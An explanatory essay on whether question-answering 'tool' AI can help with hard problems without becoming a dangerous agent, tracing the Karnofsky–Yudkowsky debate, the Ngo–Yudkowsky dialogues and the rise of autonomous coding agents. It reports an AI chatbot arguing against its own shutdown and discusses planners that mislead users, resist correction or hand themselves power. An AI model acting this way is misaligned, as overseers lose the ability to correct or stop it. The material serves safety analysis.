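# Can AI Be Useful on Hard Problems Without Being a Dangerous Agent? The Early Argument and the Evidence from Language Models

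## What was the dispute over tool AI, and what has changed since?

Tool AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that computes and reports answers or options and leaves every action to people. An agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, adjusting to what happens. An oracle only answers questions. Since about 2012, people who worry about advanced AI have argued over whether a tool or an oracle could help with very hard problems, such as working out how to make AI safe, and still be much less dangerous than an agent.

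The argument began with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Donors kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person at all intellectual work, would probably pursue goals disastrous for people unless somebody first worked out how to build a "Friendly" one. Karnofsky thought the institute had assumed without argument that an AGI would have goals at all. On 11 May 2012 he published his criticisms as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The part about tools also circulates separately, as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

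### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program generates possible routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the screen. The program gains nothing if the driver follows the route, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

He described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. A tool (1) calculates which action A would maximize some parameter P, given an existing data set D, and (2) summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. An agent (1) makes the same calculation and (2) executes A. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can write step 2 to report the calculation instead of executing A. The LessWrong post *Tools versus agents*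 illustrates the appeal with a program that looks for ways to prevent human suffering. It might come up with killing everyone as well as curing all diseases, but if it is a tool, a person reads the list before anything happens.

Karnofsky argued that the tool "ought to be our default picture" of AGI, since nearly all software already worked this way. He also proposed using a tool-AGI to work on the theory of Friendliness, where he thought it could help so much that all earlier work on the subject would be moot. He distinguished this tool, which would have no desires, from what the institute called an oracle, which he took to be either an agent locked in a box or a machine with a carefully designed desire to answer helpfully.

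Karnofsky had tried most of this out a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the institute's worries seriously. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is an edited record of their emails and a phone call that also included Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. In it, Karnofsky sketched the "Google Maps AGI" as a few lines of code that turn the user's request into a score, loop over all possible actions, predict the outcome of each, and report the action whose outcome scores highest. He thought only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn replied that the prediction function was the part that worried him. He also asked whether it wouldn't be trivial to add a main loop, a small "master" program that keeps querying the predictor and acts on the results. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for which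 packets to send to the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Karnofsky's answer on the main loop was "probably though not definitely." He called a tool AI enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, but he denied that it would be dangerous on its own.

The 2012 post also responded to some objections he had already heard. One was that a tool would have to go out and gather data. He answered that a tool takes its data as fixed and, if more data would help, can report this and let people decide. Another was that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore Friendliness theory, so the remedy was security measures. He may be right about the remedy, but his answer concedes that tools might be turned into agents.

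### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) allowed that tool AI might even turn out to be the best option, but he called it a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", which already rejects Karnofsky's line between tools and oracles. He objected that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a design. To turn it into something a computer could do, the system would have to model the user and the universe, predict how well the user's beliefs will match reality after each possible explanation, and select an explanation on that basis. This process sounds much less like a road map than the original phrase does.

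He went through the Google Maps AGI piece by piece. It cannot really loop over all possible actions, since even a route planner doesn't check every route. It would use something like A* search, a standard method that extends the most promising partial routes first, guided by an estimate of the distance left. On harder problems good estimates are scarce. Mathematicians and computer scientists took 15 years to prove that some position of the Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They got there by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new algorithms. A planner that does better than humanity on problems like this, Yudkowsky argued, has to be capable of original research and of writing its own code. (He and others pressed the point about planning much harder in 2021.)

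Reporting the answer is also difficult. The true explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. If a program reports that a certain DNA sequence will yield a protein that cures cancer, nobody may be able to check that the protein folds as claimed. Programmers could require the user to understand and accept the plan, but then the program is selecting for effects on the user. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that he will soon die of it, unavoidably, and he despairs and ends his life. This outcome scores well on all the program's criteria because the disease is gone at no cost.

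Yudkowsky responded to the claim that tools are the default by pointing out that most software acts without asking permission. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control and trading programs place orders without showing anyone a list of options. People overlook this kind of software because they don't interact with it directly.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued the argument in the comments without reaching agreement, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, as their example. Karnofsky suggested computing AIXI's plan, printing it by a fixed procedure, letting people question it, and adjusting the program until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can only aim at patterns in its own sensory input, so nobody can state a goal about the outside world in its terms, and that its plans are raw motor commands that no simple printing procedure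 would make readable. Karnofsky thought ordinary developers routinely solve such problems by building things and testing them. Yudkowsky questioned the analogy to ordinary software. He said the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, already blended 107 algorithms, and that it would be very hard to find out why it recommends a film.

Karnofsky later changed his view, though not because of this exchange. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he explained that he had assumed the tool idea was AI experts' unstated reason for ignoring the institute, and then found that they had no such reason. That is weak evidence about tool AI itself. The longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives better reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, might make an effective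 agent easier to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made it very hard to understand how a program works internally. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

### Advice, action and search

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "tool" covering two different properties, whether a system searches for a plan and whether it acts or only advises. A route planner might search thousands of combinations of roads and show a driver the fastest way from Lyon to Geneva. If the same planner is connected to the steering of a self-driving car, it becomes part of an agent, though its search hasn't changed. Advice and action are also both possible without search. A hotel clerk can hand the driver a printed card with directions, and a tram can run along its rails.

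Karnofsky's case that tool AI is safe rests mostly on its output channel. The AI gives advice instead of taking actions, so a person decides whether to carry out a plan. Yudkowsky worries about the computation that produces the plan. An AI that only gives advice can still search for plans, so his worry applies even when a person decides whether to act on them.

The seriousness of the worry depends on what the program searches over. An ordinary route planner compares roads by travel time. The driver's beliefs do not enter the calculation, so misleading her would not improve a route's score. But if the program also chose how to word its advice, and scored each wording by whether she arrived on time, a false warning about ice on the scenic road might score higher than an honest description because it would keep her on the motorway. The program could therefore mislead her even though nobody designed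 it to lie and she controlled the car throughout.

Some later writers use "tool" in another sense. On the website Keep The Future Human, the word includes powerful and even partly autonomous systems, provided they come with guarantees of meaningful human control.

### How developers make an assistant

Companies went on to build something neither man had described. The first step is pretraining, in which developers adjust the billions of numbers in a program called a neural network so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of human writing. The resulting network can continue any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may well produce three more, as if continuing an exam paper.

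Developers then train the model to follow instructions. They first train it on example dialogues in which an assistant responds well. Then they collect people's ratings of its answers and train it to give the kind of answers people rate highly. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as math problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, a checker grades them, and training strengthens whatever produced the successes. Models trained this way to work through a problem at length before answering are called reasoning models. This change matters to the dispute over tool AI because reinforcement learning rewards results, whereas pretraining rewards resemblance to human text.

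The final piece, the scaffold, is separate from the training. It is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. For example, the model writes a command to run a test, and the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again for the next step. A scaffold resembles Tallinn's "master" program of 2011, but his program had a measurable quantity to maximize, while a scaffold mostly passes along a request in ordinary language. Helen Toner, in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, describes the whole development as a single branch of technology, the GPT line, to which developers have been adding reasoning and agents.

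### The puzzle

By 2023 millions of people were using AI systems that could explain a legal clause, fix a program and draft a letter, but did nothing between messages. In April of that year West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum which side had been right. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because single systems were much more general than the tool camp would have predicted and yet "extremely non-agentic". This surprised him, since he had expected that much capability to require agency. A user called Habryka objected that the models predict human beings, who are pretty agentic, and that the chatbot Sydney had tried to talk people out of shutting it down. Addison granted that the systems had some agency, but far less than he would expect from an AI able to pass the law school admission test.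 RobertM considered the distinction irrelevant to safety, because useful answers are the ones that let you steer the future toward a narrow target, whoever does the steering.

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* also appeared on LessWrong, where one reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI but thought that the essayist Gwern, who had predicted that agents would beat tools, was winning in the end. Another reader recalled MIRI's old story about a magic broom that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room to be as certain as possible that the cauldron is full. This reader noted that a chatbot mostly shows common sense when asked for something comparable. A third attributed this to imitation, since a model trained on what people write learns what they mean by "fill the cauldron".

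Karnofsky deserves more credit than he usually gets for predicting how AI would behave outwardly, since the chatbots of 2023 were general systems that answered and then stopped. But they did not work as he had said they would. They had no separate step that scored every action, and they did not offer the transparent views into their reasoning that were supposed to make a tool trustworthy. Yudkowsky was right that their internal workings would be unreadable, but his picture of a powerful planner fitted them badly.

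However, a chatbot that drafts letters is a poor test of a claim about very hard problems. Yudkowsky's standard for a hard problem is what he came to call a pivotal act, one that stops anyone from later building AI that destroys the world. No AI system in 2023 was close to being able to perform one.

Daniel Kokotajlo's answer in West's thread has held up unusually well. He wrote that AI was heading toward agents by default, and that he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, in 2028, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without a person in the loop. By 2026 the leading systems were working as agents for hours at a stretch, and even people who had expected rapid progress were underestimating it. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI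 would complete half the time already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

General, useful systems with little drive of their own existed for a few years before the companies that made them turned them into agents. People who think the old argument failed can cite those early systems, while people who think it was right can cite the later turn to agents. The 2012 exchange does not settle the disagreement, because neither man said how hard a problem has to be before a system that only answers questions must start planning in the way Yudkowsky feared.

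## Why would a system that only gives answers be dangerous?

Yudkowsky came back to this question in September 2021, when Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI safety researcher, questioned him in two long sessions on Discord, moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI. Both agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looks very hard. Ngo thought people might not have to do it alone, because AI systems could do much of the work before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky thought any AI able to do that work would already be dangerous, even if it only printed text. He also asked readers not to present anything he said there as his main argument, since he had picked his points to meet Ngo's doubts.

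Ngo was hopeful because he expected systems trained mostly on prediction to lack much of the mental machinery that people use to pursue goals. Such a system might understand the world far better than any person and still be much less of an agent. He took GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as some evidence for this, because it could do a number of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had memorized an enormous number of shallow patterns. He suspected that just making such models bigger would not produce a true AGI, because their training did not teach them the deeper patterns of problem-solving that also make something an agent.

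### Hard problems as searches

Yudkowsky describes a hard problem as having an input that somebody can choose, a process that turns the input into a result, and a score for the result. In drug design, for example, the input is a molecule, the process is whatever the molecule does in the body, and the score is whether patients recover. Almost every molecule is useless or poisonous, so a solver needs a way to find the rare ones that score high. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism, though he doesn't mean the moral theory. A more specific term is consequentialist search, which means finding inputs by predicting their results and keeping the inputs whose results score highest.

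Ngo pointed out that some impressive thinking doesn't seem to work this way. The visual cortex, for example, seems to recognize objects by matching patterns. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that no animal consists only of a visual cortex. A cat also has to find movements that end with a mouse in its paws, wherever the mouse starts from. It may do this without ever comparing alternatives, because evolution and its own past catches and misses have adjusted many parts of its brain to serve the same end. If Yudkowsky is right about cats, then failing to find a step inside a neural network that lists and ranks options doesn't show that the network is safe, because the selection may have happened during training.

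Ngo then asked about a poet who plans only a few words ahead and still ends up with a highly polished poem. Yudkowsky answered that planning is only one way to succeed at a search, and that the danger comes from the search being strong, however it works. He asked Ngo to imagine a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but if killing the people who built it would lead to more paperclips, its outputs will tend to kill them. The world contains actions that produce more paperclips by killing people, and a strong enough search for paperclips will find them.

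The time machine example is a good argument that danger doesn't require malice. It is less informative about machines that people could build, because the time machine finds every route to paperclips by definition, while a real search would miss some. Yudkowsky conceded that even a superintelligence could not match the time machine, which could, for instance, pick winning lottery numbers. Ngo asked why developers couldn't train a search to have blind spots in the right places, or to obey a few absolute prohibitions.

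### Why a written plan can be as dangerous as an action

Ngo imagined a system that makes much better plans than any human, but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select the plans that people saw. If the system designs molecular machines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email. He called a plan "a path through time", meaning a series of steps that leads to one particular outcome rather than others. The steps lead to that outcome regardless of who carries them out. He compared asking for a planner that isn't consequentialist about its plans to asking for "nonwet water".

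Soares restated this in notes he wrote after the second session. His example is a plan for a startup that will make you rich and famous virtually every time you follow it. To be that reliable, the plan must cover how to respond to setbacks and competitors, perhaps with superhumanly good advice on finding the competitors' psychological weak points. The plan would contain these course corrections even if nothing resembling an agent wrote it.

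He compared a working plan to a laser, whose light waves reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges works against itself, and a plan full of such steps won't achieve its goal. A laser meant to hit a small, distant target also needs ways to refocus in fog and get around mirrors, just as a plan needs ways to recover from bad luck. If the people who asked for the plan change their minds, switching the AI off is like scattering the beam, and giving it a new aim is like putting a mirror in the way. By default, the corrections that protect the plan from bad luck would also work against its owners' attempts to stop or redirect it.

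Someone might object that the analogy has limits, since people often make robust plans that they can still cancel.

 

A vaccination campaign can continue through floods, strikes and broken refrigerators and still stop on the day the health ministry cancels it. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, raised a related doubt in a discussion with Yudkowsky that November. Shah found it hard to believe that a person with greatly enhanced intelligence would be unable to write a plan that helped an alien civilization and left the aliens free to correct it. Yudkowsky's claim, however, is about defaults. He thinks people could in principle build a planner that defers to its owners, but that MIRI's attempts to work out how had all failed.

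There is also a practical reason why a machine that only gives answers may not stay one, raised in a reader's comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalized dialogue between its author and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Even in chess, nobody can write down in advance what to play in every possible position, because the list would be far too long. An oracle asked for an ambitious plan in the real world has the same problem. It may find no plan, or run out of time and memory. It may recommend running some other reasoning system that decides what to do as events unfold, in which case that system has to be safe. Or it may ask for fresh observations at every stage and supply only the next step, in which case the oracle is directing what happens. The commenter allowed that a cure for cancer might be simple enough to avoid this problem, perhaps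 through an enormous amount of fast trial and error.

Other readers asked whether an oracle could teach people instead of steering them. They argued over whether a chess book written by God would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen. One was sure it wouldn't, because Carlsen would still calculate faster and blunder less. Another thought the book might contain a hundred new concepts, each so useful that the beginner could partly make up for calculating badly. If good explanations can teach people that much of an oracle's ability, people could make more of the decisions themselves.

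### The hypothetical planner

Ngo's best attempt to separate planning from agency was a planner for imaginary situations. It takes in a description of an imaginary situation and a goal, and outputs a plan that would achieve the goal there. The plan is consequentialist, in that following it would bring about the goal, but the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in the real world.

Yudkowsky granted that this was a coherent design and that it might be noticeably less dangerous, but he had some reservations. Training on imaginary situations might not produce a system concerned only with imaginary situations, just as natural selection for offspring did not produce people who care only about offspring. A plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imaginary case might do the same to its real readers. And if somebody describes the actual world to the planner as its next "hypothetical",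 the planner becomes the dangerous system he had warned about, without any internal change.

Soares predicted that many readers would object that printing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away from being a Big Scary Thing". Tallinn had made the same argument about a main loop ten years earlier.

The thought experiment shows that a planner's lack of drives does little to protect us. How well a human reader protects us depends on how well they understand the plans. Shah noted that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people following it don't realize where it leads. He thought there was a reasonable chance that human readers would be a sufficient safeguard up to the level of intelligence needed for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought a plan that powerful would be well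 beyond what its readers could check.

Ngo suggested two ways to make the planner safer. The first was to train it to output only a short, high-level description of a plan. Yudkowsky replied that a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" also safely outputs a high-level plan for saving the world. In his view, the danger depends on how much hard thinking it took to find the plan. Ngo also wondered whether training could tilt a planner so that it spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system which designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal, and that this share would have to be so small that the system never finished working out how to kill them.

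### Red cars and blue cars

The argument so far applies to planners that are already very good. Yudkowsky used an analogy with cars to argue that a system trained for harmless work would also become good at harmful work. A system that learns to drive red cars very well will be able to drive blue ones, even if it has never seen one, because the two tasks are almost the same. Its developers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't expect it to be unable to drive them just because nobody trained it to.

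Yudkowsky thought that hard intellectual work and taking over the world require similar general skills. He argued that a difficult problem contains many subproblems, and that training is likely to find one set of general patterns that helps with all of them before it finds a separate trick for each. His main evidence is human history. People have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they can design cars. Human brains evolved because our ancestors gained an advantage from chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and those brains could also build nuclear reactors.

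Ngo answered that traits found together in humans need not go together in machines. Humans evolved while struggling to survive, in groups that rewarded gaining power. They also inherit very little knowledge, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favors general learning. A neural network trained on mathematics or science goes through none of this. Evolution did hardly anything to make human brains good at science, so it might be much easier to build a machine that equals Einstein at science than one that equals him at gaining power.

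Yudkowsky accepted most of these differences and broadly agreed with the conclusion. But he thought that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will always overestimate the gap between them. Ngo said there is also an opposite bias, since people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, for example, might assume that any mind able to see could also hear.

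They disagreed more sharply over whether planning ability comes in degrees. Ngo imagined a system trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might reason very well over that period but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky focused more on what it takes to have an ability at all than on how much of it a system has. He said that asking someone in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine is not much easier than asking for millions. He also mentioned a language model that could handle about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text) after being trained on stretches of about 380. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, but a hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little.

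In their next published conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether "consequentialism" was too neat an idea to predict much about real machines. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied too much on a neat idea before, when his early writings stressed AI that improves itself. AI then became powerful in a duller way, through much more computing power. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant self-improvement to explain what happens after AI is already very capable, though he admitted he had missed the duller route. He did not think this cast doubt on consequentialism, because he considered it a much simpler idea and thought simple patterns carry over even between situations that are only weakly alike.

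Ngo later asked for advance predictions to help him tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, since probability theory is also extremely useful and never predicted a new planet. Ngo's request still seems fair. The car analogy is convincing because everyone already knows that paint doesn't affect driving, but nobody has comparable knowledge about cancer research and politics. Yudkowsky himself didn't think every skill carries over. He said people could perhaps safely design nanomachines with a successor to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding program, if the work took only the kind of thinking needed to predict how proteins fold, but he didn't believe that was the case.

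If driving skill carries over from red cars to blue ones, an AI's good behavior might also carry over from safe training situations to dangerous ones. Shah put a version of this to Yudkowsky, who said he expected the skill at optimizing to carry over but not the willingness to accept correction. His reason, as in the laser analogy, was that accepting correction goes against what makes a plan work. Shah saw no strong reason to be confident either way about whether the good behavior would carry over.

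### Shah's summary

Shah condensed the case into four steps:

1. AI will keep improving until it reaches AGI, after which either somebody careless destroys the world or somebody uses AI for a pivotal act that prevents this.
2. In both cases the AI must produce plans with an enormous impact, and the simplest way to get such plans is to forecast what will happen, look for obstacles and search for ways around them.
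3. Developers keep selecting for AI that does impressive things, which will eventually select for this kind of reasoning. But it does not determine the goals, and survival and power are useful for most goals.
4. None of the methods proposed so far seems to prevent the outcome.

Yudkowsky's corrections to Shah's draft were mostly about tone. He wanted it to say "catastrophe by default" rather than that only one kind of solution could avert catastrophe. But he was blunter than the draft about plans that people carry out. He said an AI whose plans are too weak to have big consequences is "strategically isomorphic to a rock", and that if the plans are powerful enough to save the world, having people carry them out is no significant improvement.

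Shah accepted most of what Yudkowsky says about planning, and emphatically agreed with the second step, but he rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion and was much more optimistic. He thought that measures like Ngo's would raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes deadly, perhaps by enough. He also thought a powerful search is frightening only if it has a bad goal, and that developers might give it a good enough one without much effort. He expected some coordination against the riskiest projects. As he read Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky expected a sharp change from shallow tricks to real planning, while Shah expected the tricks to become gradually less shallow.

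### An example with numbers

The dialogue with Wentworth describes a hypothetical list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth's character argues that most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with nearly everything. Most ways of acquiring power are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan won't respect them by accident. The other character suggests having people read the plans and reject the bad ones, but then notes that people may not be able to tell which plans are bad and may have to read an enormous number before they find a good one.

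Suppose a government asks an oracle for a plan to eradicate malaria, and the oracle draws candidate plans at random, scores them and reports the best. In 1 of every 100 candidates, people lose the power to intervene, for example because the plan gives control of the budget and the border posts to an automated system that no later government can overrule. Suppose also that these plans score highest, since eradication programs often fail because their funding is cancelled. The more candidates the oracle draws, the more likely it is to report one of these plans.

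If the oracle draws 10 candidates, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If it draws 500, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The oracle always recommends a harmful plan if it draws one, so these are also the chances that it recommends one. The risk rises because the oracle searches more, even though its goal is the same and each candidate is no more likely to be harmful.

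The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that harmful plans score highest. If a plan's score were unrelated to whether people could still intervene, the highest-scoring plan would be harmful 1% of the time, whether it was chosen from 10 candidates or 500. The table shows this case and two partial remedies.

| Assumption | Harmful plan reported, 10 drawn | Harmful plan reported, 500 drawn |
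|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 plans is harmful, and these score highest | 10% | 99% |
| A checker first rejects 9 out of 10 harmful plans | 1% | 39% |
| Training makes harmful plans 100 times rarer | 0.1% | 5% |
| Score is unrelated to harm | 1% | 1% |

The checker and the training help a lot, but a long enough search will overcome them if the remaining harmful plans still score highest. Changing the score works better. The government could deduct points for any plan it couldn't cancel, if the scorer can recognize such plans. If the scorer often can't, a harder search will find more of the plans it misses. The oracle could also stop looking for the best plan. If it drew 500 candidates and picked one at random from the top 50, it would recommend a harmful plan only about 10% of the time.

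Another way to avoid the danger is to keep harmful plans out of the set of candidates the system considers. Ngo pointed to this in the comments on the dialogue when he replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it is clearly wrong for chess. Other commenters explained that a chess program considers only moves on a board, so searching harder never produces anything more harmful than a strong move. One of them imagined an oracle without that limit, which advises the player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realizes that the oracle knows about his affair and deliberately loses the game.

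Ngo agreed that very agentic systems would do most tasks better, but he asked how agentic the first system able to do each task would have to be. Wentworth's list of all possible plans doesn't answer this, because no real system draws evenly from it. A language model, for instance, draws mostly from the kinds of plans people write down.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The old argument contains at least four claims, and each leads to a different prediction about useful AI. People who say that events have refuted or confirmed the argument often have different claims in mind.

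The necessity claim is that solving hard enough problems requires strong consequentialist search, whatever the system is called. It predicts that systems without such search will stall as problems get harder, and that limiting the search in a capable system will make it much worse at the hardest problems. A system that solved problems beyond the best human experts without such search, either at runtime or built in by training, would be strong evidence against the claim. If any plan that works counts as consequentialist by definition, the claim becomes nearly impossible to refute, but it then predicts nothing about how the system behaves apart from the plan. Yudkowsky told Ngo that very little is strictly necessary for every possible mind, and that he was talking about the first systems that current methods are likely to produce.

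According to the nearness claim, a system good at hard intellectual work is a small change away from one good at gaining power. If this is right, models trained for science or programming should also turn out to be good at deception, persuasion and breaking into computers, with little or no training in these. A few lines of code or a new prompt should be enough to put those abilities to use. If Ngo is right, there should be a lasting gap, with AI much further ahead of people at research than at gaining power. Theorem proving is a weak test of the two views, since both men expected it to be one of the safer cases.

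The threshold claim is that AI weak enough to be safe is too weak for the tasks that would prevent a catastrophe. Even if AI assistants wrote most of the world's software and helped to cure several diseases, Yudkowsky could still say that none of it stops anybody from building something deadly. A safe system that did one of the tasks that matter would refute the claim, and Ngo suggested alignment research as such a task. The claim is hard to test because nobody has said exactly where the threshold lies. Ngo asked in the comments why danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level, and the people who replied gave examples and intuitions but no measure.

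The competition claim is that developers will turn tools into agents because agents are more capable and more profitable. It concerns companies and their customers as much as how minds work, and it could be true even if the other three claims were false. It predicts that developers will give their models tools, memory and permission to act as soon as this works reliably enough to sell, even in fields where advice-only assistants already sell well. The claim would be less plausible if customers kept choosing the assistant that only gives advice after a capable agent became available at a similar price.

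## Why did coding assistants turn into autonomous agents?

Programmers were the first large group of customers who could choose between an AI that only gives advice and one that does the work, so their choices are a good early test of the competition claim. In about four years, the leading products went from completing a line of code to taking a bug report and returning a fix.

### From finishing a line to finishing a task

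GitHub, which hosts software projects, previewed Copilot in 2021 and launched it in June 2022. Copilot was a kind of autocomplete that suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. It was close to the tool Karnofsky had wanted, because no suggestion went into the program unless the programmer accepted it with a keystroke.

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, programmers also began pasting code and error messages into chatbots and copying the answers back. In September 2023, Copilot and its rival Cursor put a chat window inside the code editor, with direct access to the project's files, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026).

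The first coding assistant with "agentic" abilities came out in 2024, and *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that nearly all major AI providers had released a coding agent by the spring of 2025. Some of these agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches and approves the changes. Others work alone on a remote computer. GitHub introduced one of this second kind on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an entry from the project's list of bugs and requests, as she would to a colleague, and it produces a pull request, a package of changes for someone to review and merge into the program. Demirer and colleagues point out that the difference between the two kinds is fading because products like Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

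### One pass of the loop

A real bug from a trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, makes a convenient example. A function that splits text into sentences went wrong on "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" and returned each extra exclamation mark as a sentence of its own. An agent would fix it roughly like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a description of the commands it can use.
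2. The model writes a command that searches the project for the function. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text.
3. The model opens the right file and writes an edit that treats a run of punctuation marks as one ending.
4. The model writes a command to run the project's tests. Suppose one fails because "what?" now sticks to the sentence after it. The scaffold adds the error message to the text.
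5. The model revises the edit and runs the tests again. It repeats this until they pass or it gives up, and then it writes a summary.

A patient person could do all of this with a chatbot by finding the file, pasting it in, running the tests and pasting back the error. The person would then be doing the scaffold's job. Automating the copying and pasting also hands over the decisions about where to look and what to try next.

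| Decision | Autocomplete | Chat | Agent the developer watches | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to work on | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Which files matter | Person | Mostly person | Model | Model |
| What code to write | Person, with suggestions | Model drafts, person edits | Model, person approves | Model |
| What to try after a failed test | Person | Person, with advice | Model, person can interrupt | Model |
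| When to submit the work for review | Person | Person | Person | Model |
| Whether to merge it | Person | Person | Person | Person or automated reviewer |

People still choose the task and usually decide whether to accept the result. But Karnofsky's safeguard was that a person reads the proposal before anything happens, and an agent that can run any command may delete files or send data somewhere before anyone reviews its work.

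### Why Gwern expected agents to win

Gwern predicted this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and worked out most of the argument before GPT-3 existed. He thinks agents have advantages both economically and in learning.

Gwern argued that people buy advice only when they can't buy the result. Drivers, for example, would rather arrive without driving than get good directions. People are also slow. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system needs to make a decision, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The better the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing the supervisor, even if the software is worse than the supervisor in some respects. Gwern also expected supervisors to become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves.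 By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as misclicks, were deciding more and more of the games. He thought regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the change, but that the economic pressure for it would always exist.

His other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to look something up. Suppose a program has to find the melting point of a new compound, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each measurement shows only whether a sample at one temperature is solid or liquid. With random temperatures, the program needs roughly a thousand measurements or more to get within a degree. If it picks the temperatures itself, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time, and ten measurements are enough.

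Gwern's example from AI is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict the moves in human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, partly by exploring positions that never came up in those games. He adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. He admits that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act, and that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

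Both arguments apply unusually well to programming. The customer wants working software, and running the code is an easy experiment that shows whether a guess was right.

### Plans that create agents

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described how a tool could become an agent without any pressure from customers. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its owner has. The AI is itself one of those resources, and possibly the most powerful. So for almost any goal, the best plan would be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal." This step need not be explicit in the plan, which might just involve people consulting the AI constantly and always doing what it recommends.

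One reader objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent that never stops. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. Another reader expected superintelligent tools to develop gradually from earlier tools that had not turned themselves into agents. A third asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent "because each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

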